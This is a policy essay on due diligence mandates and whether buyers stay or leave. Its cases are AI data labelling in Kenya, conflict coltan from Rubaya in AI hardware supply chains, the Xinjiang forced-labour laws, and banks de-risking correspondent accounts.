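The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large AI companies, advises the buyers of data labelling, who set the budget. It recommends that they pay labellers at least the local living wage, test a task on a small group before launching it, give clear instructions, and set up a way for workers to reach them. Fairwork instead scores the labelling company, even when the client's price is what keeps wages down.

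Neither standard obliges a buyer to stay, and Meta left Sama four months after Fairwork's assessment. But shared assessments could make due diligence rules cheaper to follow. The European Union allows companies to use independent reports and multi-stakeholder schemes to look for harm, so several buyers could rely on one assessment of a contractor.

### Three labelling markets

Data labelling is at least three markets, and they differ in how easily a buyer can leave.

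| Market | Pay | What ties a buyer to its workers |
|---|---|---|
| Office-based annotation | About $301 a month at Sama during the Nairobi job study | A trained team, a secure office, sometimes a language |
| Open online platforms | Often a few dollars a day in Kenya | Very little |
| Expert work | More than $85 an hour on average at one US company | Scarce knowledge, sometimes a licence or clearance |

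*'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) gives the figure for platforms but applies it to Kenyan data labellers in general, so it may include some office staff. Mercor, which recruits specialists to train AI, announced the figure for experts in October 2025. An hour at that rate pays more than a 45-hour week did at Sama.

Office-based annotation is easy to move, as Meta's exit showed. A buyer can transfer the files in an afternoon, and low wages make it cheap to train a new team. At Sama's rate of pay, wages for 1,108 replacements during a month of training would come to about $330,000. A product delay could cost Meta far more than that, so a buyer in a hurry is easier to keep than the training cost alone would indicate.

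Language ties a buyer to a region more than to a country. A company that needs Swahili speech transcribed can't move the work to Manila, but it can move it to Dar es Salaam. Security rules limit a buyer much more, because if only cleared staff may see military images, the work has to stay where those staff live.

Buyers can leave most easily when they use open platforms. They have no team to retrain, because the platform splits the work into small tasks that a stranger can do after reading a page of instructions. A buyer may not know it has left Kenya if the platform shows the tasks to people elsewhere instead.

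A buyer of expert work has a much higher exit cost. A lab that wants cardiologists to mark its AI's answers has few other places to find them. In the model, a buyer with an exit cost of 300 would improve conditions at any penalty between 100 and 2,500. Due diligence rules are therefore most likely to improve conditions for experts, who need the help least because most have other ways to earn a living and many live in rich countries with working labour courts.

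### When a model can do the labelling

Buyers who left Congo still needed tin from somebody. A buyer of labelled data may be able to stop buying human labels altogether.

In *ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) had ChatGPT and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk classify tweets and news articles. ChatGPT's labels matched those of trained annotators about 25 percentage points more often than the crowd workers' labels, at roughly a thirtieth of the cost per label. Models have improved a great deal since. But the study used trained people's labels as the correct answers, which fits the split in the market, where machines take over the simple labels and buyers pay experts to check what machines get wrong.

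Machines can take over some of the most distressing labelling work. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a model to avoid harmful answers using another model's judgments in place of human labels of harm. Sama's staff did similar labelling for OpenAI's content filter. Replacing such workers with a model would spare them from reading violent and abusive text, but it would also take away their wages. Whether they would be better off depends on what other work they can find.

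In the model, a buyer's exit cost is the cost of its cheapest way to leave. Suppose moving to another contractor costs 85 and switching to machine labels costs 40. The exit cost is then 40, but it must exceed 60 before any penalty can lead the buyer to improve conditions. Duties on leaving would therefore have to add more than 20, and that amount rises as machine labels get cheaper.

For many tasks, replacing labellers with machine labels probably already saves the buyer money, so the exit cost is negative. These buyers drop their labellers with or without a rule, so this isn't withdrawal in the sense used here. *A Key Moment for a Growing Sector* (Militzer, 2026) describes AI as challenging earlier ideas about how outsourcing can create jobs for young Africans.

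Automation will also make the directive's effects hard to measure. If labelling jobs in Nairobi fall by half after 2029, critics will blame the law, though automation may be the cause. A fair test would compare buyers just above the turnover threshold with buyers just below it, since both can use the same models. Few AI companies are likely to be near the threshold, so the estimate may never be precise.

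### Where a mandate could push the work

Buyers trying to reduce risk could easily end up avoiding the best-documented places. The directive's scoping exercise relies on information that is already available, and for data labelling much of that is about Nairobi, because workers there sued, organised and talked to journalists. A city where workers have done none of this will look safer. A cautious buyer might move its contract there, much as ore moved to legal havens, and leave behind the workers who had made the most progress in organising.

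Contractors can also move work out of auditors' sight without leaving the city. A contractor that has to show auditors a decent office can keep a small staff there and pass the rest of the tasks to people working at home. The directive makes this a little easier, because a company that finds equal risks in several areas may start with those that involve its direct suppliers. Home workers are already hard to find. Koebler took a car to interview a data labeller in Nairobi and discovered that the driver also labelled data.

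Secrecy could be a bigger problem than relocation because it is cheap. The stay-or-leave model gave buyers three options, but labelling buyers have a fourth, which is to stay without improving conditions and prevent anyone from talking about them. Suppose strict confidentiality agreements cost 5 and cut the probability of exposure from 0.5 to 0.2. Secrecy then costs 15 + 0.2*L*, where *L* is the penalty, while improving conditions still costs 50 + 0.1*L*. Secrecy is cheaper until *L* reaches 350. Without this option, a buyer with an exit cost of 100 would improve conditions at penalties between 100 and 500. With it, that buyer would do so only between 350 and 500, and a buyer with an exit cost of 85 would never do so.

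These invented numbers illustrate a real incentive. The public learned about the footage from Meta's glasses only because some of Sama's annotators spoke despite such agreements. Unless the law limits secrecy, a higher penalty for abuse also makes secrecy more valuable to the buyer.

The most discouraging possibility is that a mandate drives out the suppliers that allow outside scrutiny. Sama took part in a randomised trial of its jobs, Fairwork assessed it, and its staff were employees who could take it to court. This produced evidence both for and against it. A rival that refused to deal with researchers and hired only freelancers would have looked better. Sama is one company and had other troubles, so its closure doesn't prove that openness drives companies out of business. But it may discourage other labelling companies from admitting researchers.

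### What data workers are asking for

The Data Labelers Association in Kenya wants better pay, better mental health services, better benefits and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, used to annotate pornography for eight hours a day and then work a second job as the human behind AI sex chatbots. Asia told Koebler that he developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder.

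Other Kenyan workers have similar reasons for organising. James Oyange took what he thought was a customer service job at a call centre and ended up moderating violent content for social media companies (Cockerell, 2025, *In Kenya's slums, they're doing our digital dirty work*). He is now trying to organise a union of digital workers. Cockerell also met Mercy Chimwani, who had worked for Meta through an outsourcing company. She was sharing one room of a half-built house with four relatives and had no electricity.

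Data labellers' experience supports an argument for mandates. The client sets the price and writes the task, but workers can bargain only with the contractor, who may have no money to give. A law that covers the client puts the duty on the party able to pay. Workers are also used to hearing that clients will leave if they complain. If lawmakers reject every rule because of that threat, conditions can never get better than clients choose to make them.

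Much of what the association wants is cheap for a large buyer. Doubling the pay of all 1,108 people from $301 a month would have cost about $4 million a year. Counselling would cost less, and dropping a secrecy clause has almost no direct cost. Lowering the cost of improvements changes the model's results considerably. If improving conditions costs 10 instead of 40, the buyer with an exit cost of 55 does so at any penalty between 25 and 350, when previously it never did. Even a buyer who could leave easily would have less reason to leave.

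Of the association's demands, an end to secrecy most needs a law that applies to every buyer. A buyer that let its labellers speak freely would be easier to embarrass than its rivals, so few will do so alone. The law could make it illegal to punish someone for discussing pay, hours or health with a union, a doctor or a regulator, while still protecting private footage and trade secrets.

Supporters of the ILO treaty think its broad coverage addresses the worry about relocation. RIPESS (2026), a network of social and solidarity economy groups, argues that broad coverage helps prevent employers from escaping by shifting between sectors, places or legal categories. It should help prevent shifts between legal categories, because the treaty covers the self-employed as well as employees, but it will prevent shifts between places only when enough countries have ratified the treaty.

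### Notice and severance

Sama's staff reportedly had six days' notice. Three months' pay for all 1,108 of them would have cost about $1 million. Severance on this scale is worth having because it would have helped the workers a great deal, but it wouldn't have changed the decision of a client as large as Meta. It might make a smaller client with a tight budget more reluctant to leave.

The client has to pay, because a contractor that has just lost its biggest customer is the company least able to find the money, as Sama's liquidation shows. The client could pay into a separate fund from the start. If it deposited 5% of payroll every month, the fund would hold 1.2 months' pay per worker after two years. This protects workers even if the client disappears, but it doesn't discourage leaving, because the client has already spent the money by then. A law could also require a payment on departure,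 which would discourage leaving, but somebody would have to collect it from a company abroad.

EU countries seem able to set a minimum notice period. The amended directive requires "reasonable notice" before a suspension but doesn't specify how long. It forbids member states to depart from many of its due diligence duties, but the paragraphs on suspension are not among them. It also lets countries write more specific rules for particular products or services. A government could probably require three months' notice for labelling contracts, or longer for teams that have handled traumatic material.

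Defining departure is harder, because a client can let its contract expire without suspending anything, and a platform can cut a worker's tasks from 40 hours a week to two without closing the account. The duty would need to depend on the drop in work. For example, if a worker's pay averaged $200 a month for six months and then fell to $20, the platform would owe the worker part of the difference for a fixed period. Platforms already record every task and payment, so the calculation would be easy, but the rule would make them more reluctant to offer steady work.

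If Kenya were the only country with such rules, buyers could avoid them by never sending work there. This is the strongest reason to impose the rules on buyers in the countries where they are based or sell their products.

### Rules that follow the work

If a due diligence rule makes a buyer liable for its labellers' conditions wherever they live, a buyer that leaves Nairobi pays its exit cost of 55, another 10 for checks in the new city, and the penalty *L* if abuse comes to light there. Even if the probability of exposure in the new city is only 0.1, moving has an expected cost of 65 + 0.1*L*. Fixing the problem in Nairobi costs 50 + 0.1*L*, which is always less. The rule therefore makes a buyer that previously would not have improved conditions at any penalty do so at every penalty above 100.

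The result depends on someone being able to find out what happens in the new city. If no one ever does, moving costs a flat 65, and the buyer leaves once the penalty passes 150. The EU directive already applies to the buyer after it moves, but it is weak at detection because companies need to review the risks only every five years unless something changes. A large labelling contract can start, cause a scandal and end between two reviews.

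It would help if a law required AI companies to keep a list of every labelling contractor and subcontractor, with the country, the number of workers and the lowest hourly pay, and to show it to a regulator on request. The EU's AI Act requires the technical documentation for high-risk systems to include labelling procedures, although its purpose is to check data quality. Adding the workers' location and pay would be a small extension, and much easier than tracing ore, because online payments to labellers leave a record.

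No such list would stop a buyer from switching to machine labels. A rule that applies wherever the work moves stops applying once no person does the work, and the more the rule raises the cost of human labels, the sooner some buyers will switch. Severance tied to the drop in human work, whatever replaces it, would at least give workers who lose their jobs some time to look for others.

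## Minerals and forced labour in AI hardware

Due diligence mandates barely apply to data labelling yet, but listed companies that make AI hardware have had to report on their minerals under Section 1502 since 2014. Their servers contain all four metals that the rule covers. Some of the tantalum may still come from eastern Congo, where an armed group has held the richest mines since 2024. Apple has told its suppliers to stop using minerals from Congo and Rwanda. NVIDIA, the main designer of AI chips, has reported no such instruction. So far, Rwanda's export figures show no sign of a second de facto boycott.

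### From the mine to the server

Tantalum comes from coltan, an ore from artisanal mines. Traders carry the ore to an exporter, who sends it to a port such as Dar es Salaam or Mombasa. A trading company then sells it to a smelter, usually in China, which extracts the tantalum with heat and acid. About five companies dominate the next step, making capacitors, according to Global Witness' *Who buys Rwanda’s smuggled coltan?* (2026). A capacitor stores a little charge, which keeps the voltage steady when a processor suddenly draws more current. Contract manufacturers attach the capacitors to boards with tin solder and build the boards into servers.

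The other three metals take similar routes. Tungsten fills the tiny vertical contacts between a chip's transistors and its wiring, and gold plates the connectors. Smelters mix ore from many mines, so nobody can trace a finished part back to a single mine. Companies concentrate their checks on smelters because there are far fewer of them than mines or factories.

Nobody knows how much tantalum and tin goes into AI hardware. The US Geological Survey publishes mine production by country and some broad uses, but it doesn't separate AI servers from phones or cars. It put world production in 2024 at roughly 2,100 tonnes of tantalum and 300,000 tonnes of tin. Suppose companies build 10 million AI processors in a year, and each one, with its share of the server, uses 5 grams of tantalum and 100 grams of tin. That would take 50 tonnes of tantalum and 1,000 tonnes of tin, or about 2.4% and 0.3% of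 world production. The amounts per processor are guesses, so the true shares could be several times higher or lower. But if AI's share of tantalum is close to 2.4%, AI companies could stop buying from Congo without much effect on total demand for its ore.

### Rubaya under M23

The mines around Rubaya, a town in North Kivu, supply about 15% of the world's tantalum. M23, a Rwanda-backed rebel group, re-emerged in November 2021, according to GAO. It had captured the mines by April 2024, and in early 2025 it took Goma and Bukavu, the capitals of North and South Kivu.

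Traders pay a tax on coltan of $4 a kilogram to M23 and another $3 to the Rwandan government, and they show the M23 receipt at roadblocks. United Nations investigators estimated that traders smuggled more than 120 tonnes a month to Rwanda between May and October 2024, and that M23 was earning $800,000 a month from coltan. The $4 tax on 120 tonnes would account for about $480,000 of that. *Violence for Sale* (Behalal, 2026) describes coltan as Rwanda's "de facto reward" in the conflict.

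M23's rule has not made the miners safe, even though its regular tax makes it resemble the "stationary bandit" in Parker and Vadheim's model. Amnesty International documented summary executions, torture, forced labour and the forced recruitment of artisanal miners in areas that M23 controls, according to Radio Okapi's *Amnesty dénonce des exactions du M23 contre des mineurs dans l’Est* (2026). Amnesty thinks the plunder of gold and coltan may amount to the war crime of pillage, according to its statement in allAfrica's *M23 Fighters Abused Miners and Trafficked Gold and Coltan to Rwanda* (2026). A source working in the Rubaya mines told Global Witness that M23 beats and fines people who defy its orders. At least four deadly landslides have hit the Rubaya mines since M23 took over.

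Rwanda's official coltan exports rose from 1,046 tonnes in 2021 to 2,743 tonnes in 2025. ITSCI, the tagging programme that helped buyers return to Congo after 2011, doubts the UN's estimate that 120 tonnes a month were smuggled into Rwanda. Eight months at that rate would come to 960 tonnes, but exports carrying ITSCI's tags rose by only about 300 tonnes in 2024. Global Witness replies that a lot of coltan was already crossing the border before M23 took the mines. Other countries recorded imports of over 2,900 tonnes from Rwanda in 2024, at least 500 more than Rwanda reported exporting. The exact volume smuggled is uncertain, but ITSCI's objection doesn't rule out smuggling on a very large scale.

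Governments have tried to cut off the trade. In February 2025 Congo made it illegal to buy from mines in Masisi, the territory that includes Rubaya. The same month the United States sanctioned James Kabarebe, a Rwandan minister whom it accused of coordinating mineral exports from Congo, and in August it sanctioned three companies for trading conflict minerals. In at least one case, sanctions redirected the trade. Tawotin, a Rwandan exporter that denies buying conflict coltan, told Global Witness it had to find another buyer because the US had sanctioned its old one.

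The US and the EU also want the region's minerals. The EU has had a raw-materials partnership with Rwanda since 2024. In December 2025 the presidents of Congo and Rwanda signed a peace deal in Washington, and Congo agreed to give American companies better access to its minerals. In August 2026 Congo and M23 agreed on a roadmap for talks, according to Euronews' *DR Congo and M23 fighters agree to roadmap for peace talks* (2026). But fighting continued a year after the Washington deal, according to ABC News' *Congo's rebel violence rages on* (2026).

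### How smuggled ore passes the checks

ITSCI stopped tagging coltan at Rubaya in December 2023, so the ore can't leave Congo certified as conflict-free. Traders get around this by having it tagged as Rwandan. Four of them told Global Witness that coltan they had smuggled from Rubaya ended up with ITSCI tags. One smuggler said he could call the Rwandan mining authorities, who would bring as many tags as he needed.

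ITSCI maintains that its system works. Since 2024 it has suspended or expelled six coltan exporters, though it has reinstated two, and in 2025 it reported 70 incidents involving implausible volumes or misused tags. The Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI), an industry body that audits smelters, had already removed ITSCI from its list of approved schemes in 2022, and in 2024 it extended the removal until at least 2026.

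Suspending an exporter does little if its customers can replace it quickly. ITSCI suspended African Panther Resources in March 2025. Traxys, a Luxembourg trading company, had been buying almost all of African Panther's coltan. It began buying from a second Rwandan exporter 18 days after African Panther's last shipment, and from a third in early May. Traxys denies that any of this coltan came from Congo. It told Global Witness that it had signed the new contracts before the suspension, and that it stopped buying Rwandan tantalum in May 2025. At least two other exporters that ITSCI suspended have worked with Better Mining, a rival tagging scheme that doesn't publish its members' names. Better Mining denies tagging conflict coltan.

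The smelter audits have a different weakness. Global Witness identified eight smelters that processed most of Rwanda's coltan between 2023 and September 2025. RMI's auditors found all eight compliant, but Global Witness believes at least four of them probably processed coltan linked to the war. An auditor checks whether a mine could plausibly have produced the ore that a smelter bought, but usually doesn't know what other smelters bought from the same mine. Suppose a Rwandan mine produces 10 tonnes a year and sells 8 tonnes to each of three smelters. Each purchase looks plausible, but the total is 24 tonnes, so at least 14 tonnes must have come from elsewhere.

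RMI rejects the claim that its audits can't ensure smelters are conflict-free. It argues that ore can sit in a warehouse for a year or more, so some of the shipments in question may not have been audited yet. That could explain some of the passes, but it doesn't solve the problem of the missing totals. RMI could address that by adding up all the smelters' purchases from each mine.

German scientists have developed a better test, which identifies where ore comes from by its chemical composition, but Rwanda has repeatedly refused to apply it, according to an expert who spoke to Global Witness. Even a routine laboratory report can raise suspicion. Global Witness saw one for a sample with a tantalum grade above 41%, much higher than is typical for Rwandan coltan.

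### Apple tells its suppliers to leave

In June 2024 Apple told its suppliers to stop sourcing 3TG for its products, directly or indirectly, from Congo and Rwanda. Apple's *Conflict Minerals Report* (2025) attributes the decision to escalating conflict, smuggling and illegal taxation, and cites warnings from UN investigators, the US State Department and RMI. Apple later told Global Witness it was concerned that certification schemes could no longer carry out the required checks.

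Lawsuits probably played a smaller part than some accounts suggest. Apple's instruction came before both the protests at the iPhone 16 launch and the December 2024 lawsuit, although RealClearWorld's *Mineral Trade Did Not Cause Conflict in the Congo*, by the economist Dominic Parker, presents it as a reaction to them. Fear of legal trouble may still have contributed, because lawyers for Congo had already written to Apple in April 2024.

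Congo filed complaints against Apple in France and Belgium that December. The Paris prosecutor dropped the French case, according to news reports listed in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Apple France and Apple Retail France lawsuit*. The Belgian complaint was still under investigation in May 2026, according to MacTech's *Apple says there’s no reasonable evidence that links suppliers to armed groups* (2026). Leaving did not protect Apple from another lawsuit. In November 2025, the campaign group International Rights Advocates sued it in the US over three Chinese smelters that had allegedly processed smuggled coltan, according to AppleInsider's *Apple's latest conflict mineral report contradicts previous complaints over their use*.

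Apple normally gives a supplier that breaks its standards between 30 and 90 days to fix the problem, and removes it only if it can't or won't. The instruction gave mines no such chance. At Rubaya, time to fix the problem would have been pointless, because no miner can make M23 leave. The OECD's guidance on conflict minerals, which is stricter than its general guidance, also tells companies to disengage immediately from a supplier if there is a reasonable risk that the supplier is connected to conflict or serious abuses. But Apple's instruction covers all of Congo and Rwanda, including Rwandan mines that produce their own coltan and parts of Congo that M23 doesn't control.

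Global Witness recommends more narrowly that companies stop buying coltan from Rwanda until M23 leaves the Rubaya mines, unless the companies have directly checked the ore's origin and grade before export. That exception gives honest mine operators in Rwanda a way to keep their customers.

It is unclear how much Apple's suppliers changed. Apple identified 234 smelters and refiners in its supply chain in 2024 and found "no reasonable basis" for concluding that any of them had financed armed groups. Its list of countries of origin still included Congo and Rwanda, partly because smelters report the origins of all their ore, not just the ore used for Apple. Apple's conclusion also relies on industry audits, although the company had lost confidence in certification in the region. Apple repeated the finding in 2026, according to MacTech.

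Apple no longer names smelters in its report to the US regulator, and Global Witness criticises it for this. The criticism is incomplete, because Apple still publishes the names in a separate document, its *Smelter and Refiner List* (2025).

The instruction applies only to metal for Apple's products, so suppliers could easily comply without the smelter buying less ore from Rwanda. Suppose a smelter buys 100 tonnes of ore, including 20 from Rwanda, and Apple's suppliers need the metal from 10 tonnes. The smelter could assign them 10 tonnes of Australian ore on paper and keep buying 20 from Rwanda. M23 and the miners would lose no income this way, though both would if the smelter stopped buying from Rwanda altogether.

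The national figures look more like the first case. Rwanda's coltan exports grew by 15% in 2025, the first full year after the instruction. China's recorded imports of Rwandan coltan had already risen from 1,571 tonnes in 2023 to 2,286 in 2024. Other buyers left too, including Ulba, a smelter in Kazakhstan that told Global Witness it stopped buying from the region in May 2024. In 2011 nobody replaced the Malaysian smelter that stopped buying Congo's tin, but this time the Chinese smelters kept buying.

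Parker argues that Apple's withdrawal repeats the mistake of the earlier boycott and will hurt miners in the same way. That argument would be strong if other large buyers had followed Apple, but total exports have not fallen. The withdrawal could still have hurt miners in particular places, such as a tin mine in a peaceful part of Congo that lost a customer, and Rwanda's coltan figures wouldn't show it. Nobody seems to have measured how the withdrawal affected miners' incomes, and at Rubaya it would be hard to separate its effects from those of M23's taxes and violence.

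### NVIDIA and other chip companies

NVIDIA's *Responsible Minerals Policy*, by contrast, asks suppliers to use conflict-free sources, "including within the DRC". This is the right instruction for a company that wants to avoid boycotting the DRC, provided someone can tell which sources are conflict-free.

NVIDIA's *Conflict Minerals Report* (2025) covers its data-centre processors and DGX servers, among other products. It found that up to 246 smelters and refiners had supplied metal for products made in 2024, and 39 of them bought from the countries Section 1502 covers. All 39 had passed RMI's audits. NVIDIA says it has no direct relationship with smelters and no independent way to determine where their ore comes from.

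NVIDIA's report lists 36 tantalum smelters, including all eight that Global Witness traced Rwandan coltan to. This doesn't show that ore from Rubaya ended up in an AI server, because NVIDIA's suppliers report every smelter that may have contributed, and the smelters mix their ore. Jiujiang Tanbre and Ningxia Orient, two of the four smelters that Global Witness thinks processed conflict coltan, deny it. But NVIDIA stayed with its smelters because of audits that probably can't detect this kind of smuggling, so its policy may not be improving anything at the mines.

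Other companies in the chip industry have stayed. The Dutch chipmaker NXP had reason to believe that some of its minerals in 2025 came from Congo or its neighbours, according to its *Conflict Minerals Report* (2026). Applied Materials, which makes the machines that chip factories use, also lets its suppliers use Congolese minerals from audited sources. Apple seems to be the exception, perhaps because a consumer brand has more to lose from a scandal than a company that sells mainly to other businesses.

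### The EU's rule for mineral importers

The EU's conflict minerals regulation (2017/821) has applied since January 2021. Companies that import more than a set quantity of tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold, as ore or metal, must check their suppliers if the minerals come from a conflict-affected or high-risk area anywhere in the world. Unlike under Section 1502 of the US Dodd-Frank Act, a tin importer that switched from buying in Congo to buying in a war zone in Myanmar would have the same duties. It could still reduce its duties by buying from Australia.

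The regulation misses most AI hardware because it doesn't cover metal inside finished products. A German refinery that imports tantalum ore has to check where the ore came from, but a company that imports a thousand servers to Frankfurt doesn't have to check the source of the tantalum in them.

The European Commission has to review the regulation every three years, but there appears to be no published estimate of whether it made importers leave high-risk areas or made miners safer. The case of Taniobis shows why one would be hard to produce. The company, which has its headquarters in Germany and a smelter in Thailand, told Global Witness that it stopped buying from Congo and Rwanda at the end of 2023. The regulation may have contributed, but Taniobis had good reasons to leave anyway, because armed groups had been raiding the Rubaya mines all year and ITSCI stopped tagging there that December.

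In 2025 the EU recognised RMI's audits under the regulation, so importers can use them to show they have met their obligations. This makes staying cheaper for importers. But if the audits miss smuggled ore, the importer gets a clean record for buying it. Recognition would be more useful if the EU required RMI to compare each mine's total sales with what it can produce.

### Xinjiang, where leaving is the aim

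Unlike most due diligence mandates, the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which US customs began enforcing in June 2022, is based on the assumption that a buyer can't improve conditions by staying. The Chinese government runs the programmes that place Uyghurs in factory jobs, and people who refuse risk detention. A buyer can't pay a factory to stop a policy the factory doesn't control. Buyers also can't find out what workers think, because workers can't speak freely to inspectors. Several large auditing companies stopped working in Xinjiang in 2020 for this reason.

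In the stay-or-leave model, spending money to improve conditions doesn't lower the probability of exposure, so *p*₁ equals *p*₀. Improving conditions therefore costs more than changing nothing, whatever the penalty. A higher penalty can only make buyers leave, which at least stops their money from supporting the programme.

The act affects AI mainly through materials rather than finished chips. Polysilicon, the raw material for most solar panels, has been an enforcement priority from the start. Chips use much purer silicon, which comes mostly from outside Xinjiang. The US government later added aluminium and copper to the list of priorities, and both go into servers, cables and cooling systems. No reliable figure exists for how much Xinjiang material ends up in data centres.

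Customs officers have stopped goods worth billions of dollars under the act. Much of this was electronics, including solar equipment, and a large part came from Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand, so stopping only direct shipments from China would have missed it. But the act can't stop Xinjiang's goods from going to other countries. Solar manufacturers set up separate supply chains, with polysilicon from outside Xinjiang for American customers and Xinjiang polysilicon for other markets. If a manufacturer sells 30% of its panels in the US and can already get 30% of its polysilicon outside Xinjiang, it can comply without buying any less from Xinjiang.

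There is very little evidence on whether the act helped the workers. Researchers can't carry out independent surveys in Xinjiang, and the Chinese authorities have continued to report moving large numbers of people into jobs through state programmes. Some people in Xinjiang work freely, and they may have lost jobs when foreign buyers left. The act doesn't require those buyers to help them, and the number of shipments stopped doesn't measure this harm. The harm may be worth accepting, because an exception for free workers would be easy to abuse when nobody can check who is free.

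The EU's forced labour regulation (2024/3015) will apply from 14 December 2027. It bans selling in the EU, or exporting from it, any product made with forced labour at any stage, so unlike the conflict minerals regulation it can apply to a finished server. Under this regulation, unlike the US act, the authorities must prove that forced labour was involved, though they may rely on other available facts when a company or a government refuses to provide information.

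The EU regulation gives companies more opportunity to improve conditions than the US act does. Before opening a full investigation, authorities ask the company what it has done to find and end forced labour, and they can decide not to investigate if the company has removed the cause for concern. They can also lift a ban once the company has dealt with the problem. This approach makes sense for a factory that takes its workers' passports, because the buyer can make the factory return them. Buyers have no such power in Xinjiang, where the US presumption should be much easier to enforce.

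Miners at Rubaya, under M23, face forced labour that no buyer can end, so buyers have much the same reason to avoid coltan from those mines as to avoid goods from Xinjiang. That reason doesn't apply to a mine in Rwanda or southern Congo whose owner could pay for safer tunnels and prove where the ore came from.

### Which supplier is easiest to drop

A hardware company can leave some suppliers much more easily than others. NVIDIA names only TSMC and Samsung as examples of the companies that make its chips, and it buys memory from three suppliers. Very few factories can make its most advanced processors. If investigators found serious abuse at one of them, NVIDIA would have to get it fixed, because leaving could mean having nothing to sell. The contract manufacturers that assemble its products, such as Hon Hai and Wistron, are easier to replace, though this would take time.

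Smelters are even easier to replace. NVIDIA lists 36 for tantalum alone and reports that it has already removed some non-compliant smelters from its supply chain. Apple has directed the removal of 203 since 2009. A smelter can in turn drop an exporter, and the exporter can drop a mine. Each of them will prefer to pass the problem on to a supplier it can easily replace, so miners tend to bear the penalty for an abuse anywhere in the chain.

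AI hardware companies can stop buying tantalum from Central Africa at little extra cost. At an assumed price of $500 a kilogram, the 5 grams in the earlier example would cost $2.50. If tantalum from elsewhere cost 20% more, switching would add 50 cents to a processor that may sell for tens of thousands of dollars. A single company can switch, and so could the whole AI industry if it accounts for only a few per cent of demand. The whole electronics industry couldn't switch at once, because the Great Lakes region produces too much of the world's tantalum.

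Helping miners would cost the same 50 cents per processor, which would raise $5 million a year across 10 million processors. That could pay for independent tests of the ore's origin, and for mines outside M23's control to meet the standard. If a mandate left companies free to choose, they would probably not spend the money this way, because an instruction to suppliers is simpler and protects them better against scandal. A better rule would let companies stop buying from Rubaya immediately, but require them to help pay for testing elsewhere before they drop a whole country.

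## Banks that dropped customers to avoid money-laundering risk

Banks have to check their customers, much as hardware companies check their suppliers, and governments can fine banks heavily for handling customers' illegal payments. When enforcement became stricter in the early 2010s, many banks dropped whole classes of customers, a practice called de-risking. The number of links between banks in different countries fell by about 30% between 2011 and 2022, and money-laundering rules were only one reason. Exporters sold less abroad when their banks lost these links.

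### How money crosses a border

Most banks don't hold accounts with each other, so many international payments go through correspondent banks. A bank in one country (the respondent) keeps a deposit with a bank in another (the correspondent), which makes and receives payments for it. Suppose a shop in Chicago buys chairs from a Bosnian furniture maker. The shop's bank pays the New York correspondent of the furniture maker's bank. The correspondent credits the Bosnian bank, which credits the furniture maker.

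A correspondent bank in New York handles a foreign furniture maker's money without ever meeting the furniture maker. Borchert, De Haas and colleagues (2023) explain in *Broken Relationships* that the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets global standards against money laundering, requires correspondents to identify everyone involved in a cross-border payment and to do due diligence on their customers. For years governments hardly enforced such rules. Then in December 2012 HSBC received a $1.9 billion fine for money laundering. In June 2014 BNP Paribas, which had set aside only $1.1 billion for its legal costs, received an $8.9 billion fine for violating US sanctions on Sudan, Cuba and Iran.

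### Why the bank closes the account

These invented figures show what stricter enforcement could do to the account of one small respondent bank:

| Per year | Lax enforcement | Strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Fee income | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Cost of review | $5,000 | $30,000 |
| Expected penalty | $10,000 (a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 million fine) | $50,000 (a 1 in 4,000 chance of a $200 million fine) |
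| Profit or loss | $35,000 profit | $30,000 loss |

The stricter review makes a fine less likely, but the fine is now 20 times as large. In the stay-or-leave model, leaving costs the bank the $50,000 fee, and staying costs it $80,000. The bank therefore closes the account, even though the customer has only a 0.025% chance of causing a fine in any given year.

By the same calculation, a bank could keep a bigger, riskier customer and drop a smaller, safer one. If the bigger customer pays $500,000 in fees and needs the same review, the bank makes $270,000 from it even if the expected penalty is four times as high.

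The chance of a fine is the hardest number to estimate, and banks may have overestimated it. The International Monetary Fund noted in 2016 that the big US cases involved "repeated, systematic, and egregious" violations, so a bank deceived by one customer was probably in much less danger than HSBC. But a bank acts on its own estimate, and losing a $50,000 account costs little compared with a possible fine.

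### How many links disappeared

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, has published counts of correspondent links based on messages sent through SWIFT, the main network for international payments. Rice and von Peter (2020), in *On the global retreat of correspondent banks*, used these data to show that the number of links fell by 20% between 2011 and 2018. By 2022 the fall had reached about 30%, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Correspondent Banking in the South Pacific* (2023).

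Small island economies lost the most. A BIS committee, CPMI (2023), reports a fall of 63% in Melanesia and 52% in the Caribbean, compared with 19% in North America. The average Caribbean country had direct links with about 35 other countries in 2011 and 19 in 2022.

Few places lost access completely, because banks can route a payment through a third country. In eight emerging economies that the World Bank surveyed, the effect on the wider economy was limited, and local banks and money-transfer firms managed with fewer, more expensive links. Worldwide, the number of payments rose by 61% and their value by 37% between 2011 and 2022.

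The growth in payments is less reassuring than it looks because, as Rice and von Peter point out, it could partly reflect longer chains of banks. A $100 payment that used to go directly can generate two messages and count as $200 if it now passes through a third country. World totals also can't show whether small firms lost their access while big ones sent more.

### What exporters lost

Borchert and colleagues studied exporters in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey between 2011 and 2020. They asked local banks whether and when they had lost correspondent banks. They used difference-in-differences to compare exporters in towns where at least one bank branch had lost a correspondent with similar exporters in towns where none had yet.

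In the year of the loss, firms in the affected towns became 3.8 percentage points less likely to export than the comparison firms. After four years the gap was 35.2 points. The affected firms replaced only some of the lost exports with sales at home, and after four years they employed 11.8% fewer people.

*The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (IPP Media, 2024), by two of the researchers, describes a later version of the study that compares firms by whether their own main bank had lost a correspondent. Firms whose bank had lost one were 5.2 percentage points less likely to export at first and 19.8 points less likely after four years, by which time their export revenue was 57% lower. Smaller and younger firms suffered most, probably because they found it hard to switch banks. The study is due to appear in the Review of Financial Studies as *Broken Relationships*,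 by Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues. According to its abstract, some firms also closed.

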